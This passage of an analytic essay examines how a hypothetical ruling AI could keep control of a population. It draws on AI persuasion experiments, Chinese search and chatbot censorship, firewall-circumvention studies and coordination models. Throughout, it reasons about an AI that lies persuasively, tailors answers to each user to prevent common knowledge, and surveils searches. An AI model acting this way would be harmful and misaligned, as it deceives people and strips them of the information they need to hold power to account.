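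Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had only a small effect, and only on attitudes, so the text mattered more than its position. The summaries were generally more persuasive to people who already trusted AI, which means a feared government's AI might not have the same influence as a familiar commercial product.

### Persuasion by conversation

A chatbot can also answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

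The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had paid time for research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

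AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

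A ruler willing to lie could use a chatbot to sway opinion. Suppose a nurse asks it whether she should join a strike. It could give her dozens of claims about pay, patient safety and past walkouts, too many to check during a break, and some could be false. It could do the same for every other nurse at once, which no staff of human propagandists could manage.

AI also affected behaviour. In one experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But giving away a few pence is a much smaller decision than going on strike or reporting a colleague to the police.

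Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

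A lasting shift of 1.9 points is still notable for a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Ten such conversations would probably leave a shift of less than 19 points, because the people who are easiest to persuade will have changed their minds already and the rest may tire of hearing the same case. But a ruler could keep renewing the effect through the systems that people use every day, so the rapid fading would limit a ruler less than it limits a campaigner who gets one conversation.

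### Controlling every source at once

A ruling AI might control the search engine, the chatbots, the news and the schools all at once. No experiment has created this condition. The closest is *The Multiple Platforms Effect*, which studies exposure to similarly biased content on several online platforms, but its participants had grown up with other sources and could go back to them afterwards.

Complete control over information could make the effects larger than in the experiments. Participants who saw biased rankings could still find the opposing pages at the bottom of the list, but a ruling AI could delete those pages. It could also repeat the same message for years, and nobody would be free to publish a warning like the one that reduced the VMP from 39.0% to 22.1%. The effects were strongest when people knew little about the subject, and a ruling AI could keep them ignorant of many subjects,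 especially events in distant cities.

But people learn less from a source they know is controlled. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that the other hospital is on strike, and that an uncensored search engine would find a page about a real strike 90% of the time. If she fully trusts the search engine, an empty results page should lower her estimate to about 9%. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it hides strikes, her estimate should fall only to about 45%, and her cousin's phone call should now influence her more than the search results do.

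People in the experiments had no particular reason to suspect tampering. Those who noticed the slant on their own shifted their opinions even further toward it, so people under a ruling AI might defer to a search engine they knew to be biased. The experiments with warnings suggest otherwise, as does the finding that AI summaries persuade people less when they trust AI less. None of these experiments tested how citizens respond to gatekeepers they know a government controls, so evidence on that has to come from the record of state censorship.

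Even a trusted gatekeeper would have more influence over some beliefs than others. It could persuade the nurse that no other hospital is on strike, because she can't see the other hospitals, but it would have a harder time persuading her that her own ward has enough staff. A ruler would have to be accurate about most of what she can check to keep its influence over her other beliefs. It might answer her questions about bus times and medicines honestly for years and hide only news of the strike. It might also leave a few mildly critical articles near the top of the results, as Epstein and Robertson did to mask the bias in their experiments.

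## How states hide information and who still finds it

The experiments on search rankings and chatbots were brief, but China has censored the internet for more than two decades, so people there have had plenty of time to notice the censorship and look for other sources. Tools for reaching blocked websites have been cheap for much of that time, but few people use them to read forbidden news.

### Fear, friction and flooding

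In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means punishing people for publishing or reading something. Friction means making information slower, harder or more expensive to find, but not impossible, for example by slowing a website down or blocking it for everyone without special software. Flooding means publishing so much other material that few people come across the unwelcome information.

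HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) gives a recent example of censorship through fear. After a mudslide in August 2026 hit Gyirong Port, on the Tibet-Nepal border, Chinese authorities punished at least ten people for "spreading rumors" online about the death toll. They also censored footage and kept foreign journalists out of the area.

The best-known example of flooding comes from China, where Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimate that officials and their helpers post about 448 million social media comments a year while posing as ordinary users. Most of these comments praise the country or change the subject, and few argue with critics. At 50 tokens per comment and $0.40 per million tokens, an AI could write a year's worth for about $9,000. Getting people to read them is harder. When the *People's Daily* opened an account on Threads, an American platform where it can't delete critical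 replies, HRIC found that one of its cheerful posts had over three thousand views but only eleven likes, and that replies mocked it.

Roberts argues that fear is a poor tool for controlling a whole population, because people learn from a threat that there is something worth hiding. She says the Chinese government mostly uses fear on journalists, activists and others with large audiences, and friction and flooding on everyone else.

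Friction works because most people don't expect to gain much from looking. Suppose it would take the nurse ten minutes to reach a blocked foreign news site. She would spend an hour to get important news about hospitals, but she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the site has any, so the visit is worth about three minutes to her and she doesn't bother. A union organiser who would spend ten hours to get the same news values the visit at 30 minutes, so he makes it. The censor doesn't need to know who either of them is for the obstacle to stop her but not him.

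The nurse would make the visit if she thought the chance of finding important news was above about 17%. A notice saying "this page is forbidden" might convince her that it was, and so might an unexplained illness on her ward. Friction therefore works best when people don't notice it and have no urgent reason to look.

### What Chinese search engines leave out

China's national firewall blocks foreign websites. Encryption usually hides which page someone is reading, so the firewall has to block a whole site or none of it, and users who try to open a blocked site see a connection error. Search engines can be more selective, showing a site to someone looking for recipes and omitting it for someone looking for a dissident. The second person may never learn that the site exists.

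*Missing Links* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, measured search censorship on eight platforms: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, the social platforms Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong. Citizen Lab first needed a way to tell a censored search from one with no matches. On Bing, for example, it searched for pages that contained either the word "microsoft" or the phrase it was testing. Such pages exist, so an empty result meant that the phrase had triggered a censorship rule. A program then cut the phrase down piece by piece until it found the exact words responsible.

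Citizen Lab tested the names of 18,863 notable people with Wikipedia entries and found that 1,054 of them, or more than one in 18, were censored on at least one platform. It then tested 505,903 keywords from thousands of censorship lists that researchers had found on other Chinese products. This uncovered 60,774 different rules, each a word or a combination of words. Many concerned pornography, drugs or gambling, which plenty of democracies also restrict.

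The platforms enforce these rules in two ways. Hard censorship blocks the query, so the user gets no results. Soft censorship limits the results to pages from approved websites or posts from verified accounts. Search engines almost always used soft censorship for names, as the table shows. The last column covers 326 websites that came up when Citizen Lab searched for 83 softly censored names.

| Search engine | Names censored | Of these, names with no results at all | Websites allowed for a censored name |
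|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 219 | 2 | about 70 or about 300, depending on the name |
| Bing | 189 | 0 | 92 |
| Sogou | 282 | 2 | 13 to 67, depending on the name |

Most of the approved sites were state-licensed news outlets, and most of the rest belonged to the government or the Communist Party. A search for "hospital strike" might therefore return articles about improvements in hospital pay instead of an empty page.

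Citizen Lab suggests that companies prefer soft censorship partly because a user who gets no results may switch to a rival. Soft censorship would also suit a ruling AI with no rivals, because it is harder to notice. Weibo seems to have moved toward less noticeable censorship years ago. A 2014 study that Citizen Lab cites found 693 search terms that produced an explicit censorship notice. A few months later, most of them still produced no results but no longer showed the notice.

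The number of censorship rules on a platform is a poor measure of how much it hides. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi, the surname of China's leader, many of them aimed at puns and insults. Bing had one, which applied to every query containing the character. To compare the platforms, Citizen Lab used Bing's Canadian version to count how many web pages matched each rule. By this measure, Bing censored politics and religion more broadly than Baidu, while Baidu was stricter about sex, illicit goods and other crime. Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet been able to fully analyse the findings.

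Broad censorship rules also hide harmless things. Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for Winnie, and people often mock Xi by comparing him to Winnie-the-Pooh. After the protest on Beijing's Sitong Bridge in 2022, one platform censored a Hong Kong actor whose name includes the character for "bridge". Such mistakes are less risky for a ruler than false arrests, since few people will protest over a censored name, but each odd gap suggests that somebody is filtering the results.

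A capable AI should make fewer of these mistakes because it can tell from context whether someone is looking for a violinist or an insult. As of 2023, Citizen Lab had not seen any platform use machine learning for real-time political censorship. It thought this was probably because such a system would need to understand in detail what was sensitive each day. The language models of 2026 come much closer to that understanding, and they could also recognise a new pun before anyone added it to a list.

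Relying on people also makes censorship inconsistent and prone to leaks. The Chinese state makes companies responsible for what appears on their platforms, and each company compiles its own list of banned terms, so a term blocked on one platform may be allowed on another. Employees sometimes leak instructions. HRIC describes a leaked list of 5,241 sensitive terms from ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, and a leaked order from the internet regulator to delete part of a documentary about a Cultural Revolution leader. A ruling AI could apply one policy everywhere without human moderators who might leak it. Outsiders could still test its search engines, as Citizen Lab did, if they were able to send queries to them.

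Citizen Lab measured only the automatic censorship of searches. Platforms also delete posts and users censor themselves, so even a search that triggers no censorship rule may return misleading results.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether making forbidden news easier to reach is enough to get people to read more of it. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the most elite in China, and followed them for 18 months. They set aside 331 who already used tools for getting past the firewall, and randomly gave two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free subscription to one of the best tools available, worth $25 a month.

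Only 53% of the students who received the subscription and no further encouragement activated it, despite six reminders. Ignored messages don't explain this, since 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

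Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained that these sites often reported sensitive events differently. The newsletters had no visible effect on reading. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students with the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site.

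The payments ended in March 2016. Over the remaining 14 months, encouraged students who had activated the tool still spent 4.4 more minutes a week on the *New York Times* than those who had received only the tool. Their reading time rose to 157% above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media barely mentioned, they spent about 9 minutes on the site, compared with 2 minutes for students with access alone, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

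The reading changed what these students knew and thought. They were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's 2014 Umbrella Movement. Hardly any students claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", a protest Chen and Yang invented to catch bluffing. The encouraged students also reported 21% less trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

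Uncensored news did not improve all of the students' judgements. Those encouraged to read it expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while the others expected about 3,363, which was closer to the actual close of 3,307.

Chen and Yang think students with access alone read so little news mainly because they underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news, which they had never had a chance to sample. In the earlier example, the nurse's 5% estimate is too low, and she will never correct it because it keeps her from looking. Fear probably doesn't explain the students' behavior, since they knew that the tool logged their activity, and most of the men and women in the study still used it to visit pornographic sites at least once. They weren't devoted to the government either, since 69% said at the start that they did not completely trust it. Almost all of them knew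 that censorship existed.

Habit could also explain why the students kept reading, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. Students also had reasons other than news to keep the tool. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their subscription, but so did nearly 21% of those given access without encouragement, who had read almost no foreign news.

News spread slowly from the readers to other students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. With access alone, fewer than 2.5% of all students would read foreign news regularly. In rooms of four, their influence would raise the average student's chance of a correct answer by less than one percentage point. If everyone were also encouraged to read, about 45% would do so regularly, and the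 same calculation gives a rise of about 17 percentage points on top of what the readers learned themselves. Chen and Yang's own, more careful model similarly predicts that the censorship would survive if many more students had access, but that encouraging all of them would eventually inform the whole student population.

The students were young, educated and unusually free to experiment, so the general public might show even less interest. But the experiment ended in 2017, when the Chinese authorities were only beginning to regulate these tools by law. The two economists note that the government could already have disrupted the tools far more than it did. It stepped up disruption around the annual meeting of the national legislature, and presumably held back the rest of the time because businesses needed the connection. A ruling AI might avoid that compromise by opening foreign sites to an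 engineer who needed technical manuals while blocking them for a neighbour who didn't.

### Who gets through and why

The people who paid for access before the experiment came from richer and politically better-connected families than the other participants. They made up 22% of the sample at the more elite university, whereas Chen and Yang estimate that between 1% and 8% of all Chinese internet users regularly buy access. Some buyers want foreign news, but others need Google for work, have friends abroad or want entertainment.

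Censors have a reason to leave entertainment alone, because blocking it can lead people to get past the firewall. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Roberts, which found that 53% of the Instagram users whose posts showed a location in mainland China kept using the site, which they could do only by getting past the firewall. In a single day, one app for doing so rose from 1,229th place to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The number of new Twitter accounts in the country rose by more than 600%, even though China had blocked Twitter since 2009.

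Most of the newcomers were not looking for politics. Almost 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But the software made blocked political pages as easy to open as photographs, and some people opened them. On the day of the block, blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia had about 160,000 more views than usual. Over the next days, the pages that gained most included ones about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. In the better-known Streisand effect, an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Here, the block led people to other censored pages, while Instagram itself lost users.

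Despite the apparent contradiction, these numbers are compatible with the Beijing experiment, where access alone also led few people to political information. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram after the block. Even if each extra Wikipedia view came from a different one of them, at least 98% looked at none of those pages that day. But in a country as large as China, 1% or 2% of the people affected by a sudden block can still be a large number.

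The Streisand effect, in which censorship draws attention to what it hides, occurs on a smaller scale. When China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 over its coverage of the country's leaders, students in Chen and Yang's experiment who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine.

A crisis can have a similar effect without any new censorship. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, a 2022 study by Keng-Chi Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld, found that more people in China got past the firewall to use blocked sites after the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020. They looked for news of the virus and for unrelated material that the state had censored for years. A comparison with other countries hit early by the pandemic suggests that spending more time at home online does not fully explain the increased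 interest in old political topics.

Friction is therefore likely to fail in a crisis, when many people become curious at once. The nurse who would not spend ten minutes on foreign news in an ordinary week might spend an evening on it when her patients start dying. A ruling AI could avoid the mistake of suddenly blocking a popular photo site. Crises would be harder to avoid, but it could close the remaining routes to foreign news before people wanted them. If it ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign sources outside its control, and people would have to rely on what they had seen themselves or heard from others.

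### Making the search an offence

A state can also deter the minority who are determined to find blocked information by punishing them for looking at it. When Chen and Yang ran their experiment, they knew of no case in which China had charged someone just for browsing a blocked site, but it did prosecute people for spreading what they found there.

Since 1 September 2025, anyone in Russia who deliberately searches for and accesses material that the state classes as extremist can be fined 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly $40 to $60). The law explicitly covers people who use software to get past blocks. The justice ministry's list of extremist material has more than 5,000 entries, so few Russians can know everything on it. Officials said that the police would have to prove intent and that ordinary users had nothing to fear.

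The first case to attract wide attention was in Kamensk-Uralsky, in the Urals. The authorities accused a 20-year-old man of looking up the Azov brigade, a Ukrainian unit, and the Russian Volunteer Corps, whose members are Russians fighting on Ukraine's side. A court fined him 3,000 roubles in December 2025. The case shows that Russia can use the law, but one small fine is weak evidence of how often it will.

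The fine alone would barely deter someone who wanted the information. If the police traced one search in twenty, a search would cost at most 250 roubles (about $3) on average. But a conviction also puts someone's name and reading habits in a police file. People who can't tell what is on the list may avoid whole subjects, as Wikipedia readers seem to have done after the Snowden disclosures, though nobody had threatened to fine them.

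Such a law also requires surveillance, which friction doesn't. A slow or blocked website deters people whether or not anybody records their visit, but a ruler who wants to punish searches must know who made them. A ruling AI that ran the search engine could find this out easily, but it would still have to decide whether the nurse had searched "deliberately", unless it dropped that requirement. Publicising the punishments would also show everyone which subjects were worth knowing about, which is the disadvantage of fear that Roberts describes.

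### Censored chatbots

China requires companies to censor their own chatbots, as it does with search engines. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under an official technical standard, companies must test for this with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, some of which also concern politics and history, so companies can't comply by making a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

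Companies can censor a model by removing forbidden material from the text it learns from, training it to avoid certain answers, or using a separate filter to check each question and reply. In September 2026 the internet regulator reported that a campaign against abuses of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and taken action against over 2,400 websites and apps. According to HRIC, the notice also described tighter screening of training material and outputs.

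Tests show that the controls work, though unevenly. In January 2025 the security company Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on topics sensitive in China, and it refused to answer about 85% of them. Promptfoo had chosen the questions to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't measure how often R1 refuses in ordinary use. Jennifer Pan and Xu, the political scientist who studied the Golden Shield, published a study in 2026 in which they asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

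A chatbot's refusal to answer resembles hard censorship, since the user can see that something is off limits. An inaccurate answer is closer to soft censorship, but more thorough, because the chatbot can give a state newspaper's version in its own words without naming the newspaper. Someone who gets filtered search results can at least see that every link leads to a state newspaper.

The makers of many Chinese models release them openly, so anyone with the skill can alter them. Global Voices notes that a large share of their users are developers, including many outside China. Open release weakens the censorship for the skilled minority who can run their own copy, but not for people who use an official app on their phones.

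Censorship has also been weaker in languages other than Chinese. China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in 2026, requires online platforms to delete and report material that undermines ethnic unity. Oliver Lopez, a student at the University of Edinburgh, tested whether AI models could help platforms do this in minority languages. The models he tried still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. He found that the state was making progress in building minority-language data for its own use, but that this progress had not reached commercial models.

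His essay reports a small test of hate speech, so it can't show that the same models would discuss a forbidden protest in Mongolian. Other systems do censor minority languages. Citizen Lab found that Bing restricted searches containing the Uyghur words for "freedom" and "our homeland". But translating a list of forbidden words is much easier than training a model to avoid forbidden topics in Kazakh, because the training requires large amounts of text that may not exist in that language.

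A ruling AI would probably know every major language well and could close most of these gaps. It might still have trouble with the smallest languages, and with dialects and slang that people rarely write down. But a chatbot could decline to answer any question it didn't understand. Speakers would then notice the censorship more often than other people, but they still wouldn't get the information from the chatbot.

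## How fear and hidden information prevent protest and mislead the ruler

Even if every nurse in a hospital wants to strike, they may all still come to work. The ruler can easily dismiss three strikers but can dismiss three hundred only by closing wards, so each nurse has to guess how many colleagues would walk out with her. A ruler who convinces the nurses that few would join can keep the hospital open without making any of them more content.

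### Waiting for others to go first

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described such decisions by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of other people who must join before that person does. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

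Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first rioter breaks the window as before, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. A newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Hiding people has the same effect as replacing them. Suppose each person in the original crowd sees only half of those already taking part, rounded down. After the first person acts, the person with threshold 1 sees nobody, because half of one rounds down to zero, and so doesn't join. The protest stops at one person, even though everyone is as angry as before.

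Almost anything would stop that crowd, so a sturdier one better shows how surveillance and suppression work together. Suppose that 20 of 100 hospital workers will strike whatever the others do, and that the other 80 have thresholds from 1 to 40, with two people at each number. Surveillance frightens the 80, so each of them needs to see ten more strikers before joining. Suppression hides half of the strikers.

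| What the ruler does | Number on strike, step by step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 60, 100 |
| Surveillance only | 20, 40, 80, 100 |
| Suppression only | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| Both | 20, and nobody else joins |

Either measure alone only slows the strike. With both, the 80 waverers see ten strikers, but even the boldest of them now needs to see eleven before joining. The ruler can then dismiss 20 people instead of facing 100. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If surveillance raised thresholds by 20 instead of ten, it would stop the strike alone.

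Real people don't follow their thresholds this mechanically. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which each person had a small chance of acting too early, hanging back or dropping out. This randomness made the outcome depend less on who was in the crowd, and it sometimes started a protest in a group that had too few natural instigators. At the lower of their two main noise levels, a person with a threshold of 25% has about a 0.7% chance of acting when nobody else has, so among 1,000 such people, about seven would act at any one step. A ruler who had arrested every known organiser would still have to deal with those seven before others saw them. Macy and Evtushenko also found that the effects of chance grew with the size of the group, which would make this problem worse for a ruler of millions.

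### Knowing what others know

The nurse may also hold back because she can't tell what her colleagues have heard. Suppose she and a colleague would each strike if sure the other would too, and each privately receives a message that the strikers in the other city have won. Neither knows that the other has heard the news. If someone then reads the message aloud in the canteen, each sees the other hear it. The victory is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The two may now strike, even though they had already heard the news privately.

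The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used this idea to explain why public ceremonies matter even when everybody knows what the speakers will say. It also helps explain why the blank sheets of paper in China's protests of November 2022 worked so well. Nothing was written on them, but everyone who saw one knew what it meant and knew that the people nearby did too.

A ruler can therefore let people learn a lot as long as they can't tell who else has learned it. State newspapers made this hard because all their readers saw the same page. A ruling AI that wrote a separate answer for each user could tell half the nurses about the strike and leave all of them unsure what the others had read. Even a nurse who got past the friction to reach a foreign news site could not assume that anyone else had done the same.

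Disinformation can also silence people indirectly, according to Talgatova's (2026) review of research on information control, because those who stop trusting information may disengage. For example, a nurse who believes no reports of a strike won't know that others are striking, even when some of the reports are true.

Gossip can weaken a ruler's control over information, but more gossip does not always weaken it further. In the model from *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda has the most impact when information hardly passes between citizens or passes almost perfectly, and less in between. Hospital gossip, which is reliable about people's own ward but patchy about the next building, might be close to the worst case for a ruler.

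Fear can depend on common knowledge too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a "panopticon bluff", in which a government lets people believe that it sees everything and so gets more obedience than its surveillance could enforce. If people watch the surveillance fail in public, each person learns that the others saw it too, and their fear can quickly turn to anger.

### Bluffing about strength

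The number of strikers needed also depends on the ruler's strength, which citizens can't observe directly. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that falls if enough citizens join an uprising. Each citizen has slightly different, imperfect evidence about how many that would take, and the regime can secretly spend resources to make all of this evidence overstate its strength. The citizens are rational and know that it may be doing so.

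They can't simply subtract the exaggeration, because how much to subtract depends on how strong the regime really is, which is what they are trying to find out. A regime that can only just survive exaggerates most. A very strong one hardly needs to, and one that is bound to fall would be wasting its money. So when the nurse reads that the government could outlast any strike, she can't tell whether it is secure or is shaky and spending heavily on appearances.

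In Edmond's main result, with a fixed number of sources, the regime becomes harder to overthrow if each source is precise enough, which may seem backwards. Roughly, precise sources give everyone similar impressions, so a single distortion discourages everyone by about the same amount, and each person expects the others to be discouraged. If the sources are very noisy, the distortion gets lost among the other errors.

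Adding sources usually works against the regime, because citizens learn more in total and the regime has more to falsify. The exception is when information control has strong economies of scale, so that falsifying many sources takes little more effort than falsifying one. *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond 2007), an early draft, reported that manipulation could still help the regime when citizens also had good private information that the regime could not manipulate.

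A ruling AI that wrote the news, the search summaries and the chatbots' answers would come close to this exception, since one instruction could change them all. On this point, the theory supports the claim that suppressing information would help an AI keep control. But the result is purely mathematical. Edmond's model has no opposition leader who answers the propaganda, and its citizens can't learn over the years how often official figures are wrong.

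### What Chinese censors deleted

If rulers fear joint action more than unhappiness, their censors should try harder to remove calls to gather than to remove insults. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Starting in the first half of 2011, their software collected over 11 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese social media sites, and later checked whether each one was still there. Censors removed about 13%, mostly within a day.

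The three researchers then examined 87 bursts of posts about particular events. When an event had drawn crowds or might do so, such as the 2011 protests in Inner Mongolia, the share of posts deleted rose by about 27 percentage points on average compared with the same topic at quieter times. It did not rise for bursts about government policy or other news. Within the bursts about crowds, censors deleted posts that supported the government as readily as posts that attacked it. They even deleted posts about a rumour that had sent shoppers rushing to buy iodised salt as protection against radiation from Fukushima. Censors also deleted many posts that contained pornography or criticised the censors themselves.

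A study of posts that were published and then removed misses those that websites block before publication. To include these, King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites in an experiment published in 2014. Posts about events with the potential for collective action were again much more likely to be censored, whether they supported or opposed the government.

Later research has narrowed the finding. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that some of the criticism that survived in the original data came from people answering official requests for comments on policy, and that unsolicited criticism was more likely to be censored. In *Who, Not What* (2021), Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller studied which users a social media company reported to the authorities, and concluded that the user's influence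 often mattered more than the content of the post. Censors also left many posts about protests online. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) found millions of them among 13.2 billion posts published on Weibo between 2009 and 2013.

Censorship has changed since then as well. In 2023, Citizen Lab's tests found hundreds of rules against puns and insults aimed at Xi, which suggests that the system does not tolerate criticism of the leader. There is still good evidence that censors in the early 2010s treated gathering as more dangerous than complaining, but the case for the broader idea that Chinese people could safely criticise the government is now much weaker.

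### What fear hides from the ruler

Because the nurses stay silent, neither their colleagues nor the ruler can discover what they think. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", stressed in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that such pretence encourages more of it. A nurse who praises the hospital's management to protect herself makes it a little harder for the next nurse to complain.

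Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called the ruler's resulting problem the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has to hurt people, the less he can learn from their declarations of support, since the loyal and the terrified say the same things. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Wintrobe argued that dictators respond by buying loyalty as well as using repression, often paying groups such as the army more than they would need to if they knew how much support they really had.

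When critics are afraid to admit their views, the ruler can't rely on a poll to measure its support. Suppose that 60% of nurses support the ruler and that one critic in ten admits to being a critic. A poll of nurses would show 96% support. It would show the same result if real support were only 20% and critics were so frightened that only one in twenty admitted it. The ruler could correct the figure if it knew what share of critics were lying, but that share depends on how frightened they are, which the poll doesn't measure.

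Indirect questions can reveal some of the opinions people hide. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same statements plus one supporting the ruling party. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% of people support the party, although nobody has revealed a personal answer. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used this method in China and found that between 50% and 70% of respondents supported the Communist Party, compared with over 90% when asked directly. Even the lower figures may be too high, because some people probably did not trust the method. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

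A ruler can also become misinformed through its choice of advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression reduces the immediate threat to his rule but raises what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty than on competence when choosing advisers, which makes serious mistakes more likely. In this model, even a fully rational dictator can end up in an informational bubble. A ruling AI that did its own analysis would avoid this problem because it would not need advisers who might betray it.

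### Why some rulers leave critics alone

Allowing some free reporting is one way out of the dictator's dilemma. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), considered a ruler who can't tell whether officials are doing their jobs. Journalists can report that a hospital has no medicines, and the ruler can dismiss its director. But the nurses read the same article and may conclude that the government is incompetent.

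How much the ruler gains from the article depends on where the ruler's money comes from. A ruler who relies on a working economy loses revenue when officials do their jobs badly. One with plenty of oil can afford bad officials, and so would be expected to censor more. The three economists found this pattern in data covering many countries over time, with less media freedom where oil was more abundant, particularly in non-democracies. A ruling AI might resemble the oil-rich ruler. If machines produced everything it needed, it could ignore badly run hospitals unless it cared about patients.

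Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) explains how a ruler might get the benefits of free reporting with less of the danger. In his model, the central government lets journalists expose local officials, but permits fewer of these stories when social tension is high. Local officials still have reason to behave because they might be exposed, while citizens see some scandals without learning how widespread the trouble is. The model also implies that a ruler who loses control over one source of information, such as the internet, may tighten control over the others.

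*Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change* reaches the compatible result that open information helps a ruler find and fix discontent but also helps citizens coordinate. Whether it stabilises a regime therefore depends on how strong the regime is and how well it can target its remedies. For example, a ruler that can raise nurses' pay within a week of the first complaint has much less to fear from an honest newspaper than one that can only promise an inquiry.

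The Weibo data suggest that this kind of learning was possible in China. Qin, Strömberg and Wu found that posts about protests helped predict specific events, and online accusations of corruption helped predict which officials would later be charged. A ruling AI could get the same warnings from private complaints that it never published, but only if people still thought it safe or worthwhile to complain.

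### East Germany in 1989

East Germany combined the Stasi's very heavy surveillance with weak control over information, since most East Germans could watch West German television at home.

The Stasi was good at finding organisers. On 1 June 1989 it reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, of whom about 60 formed the hard core. It also knew much of what made people unhappy. In September it listed empty shops, poor medical care and restrictions on travel as reasons why so many wanted to emigrate. Yet on 31 August, when the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 might break out the next day, a colonel from Gera assured him that it would not and said that preventing one was their job.

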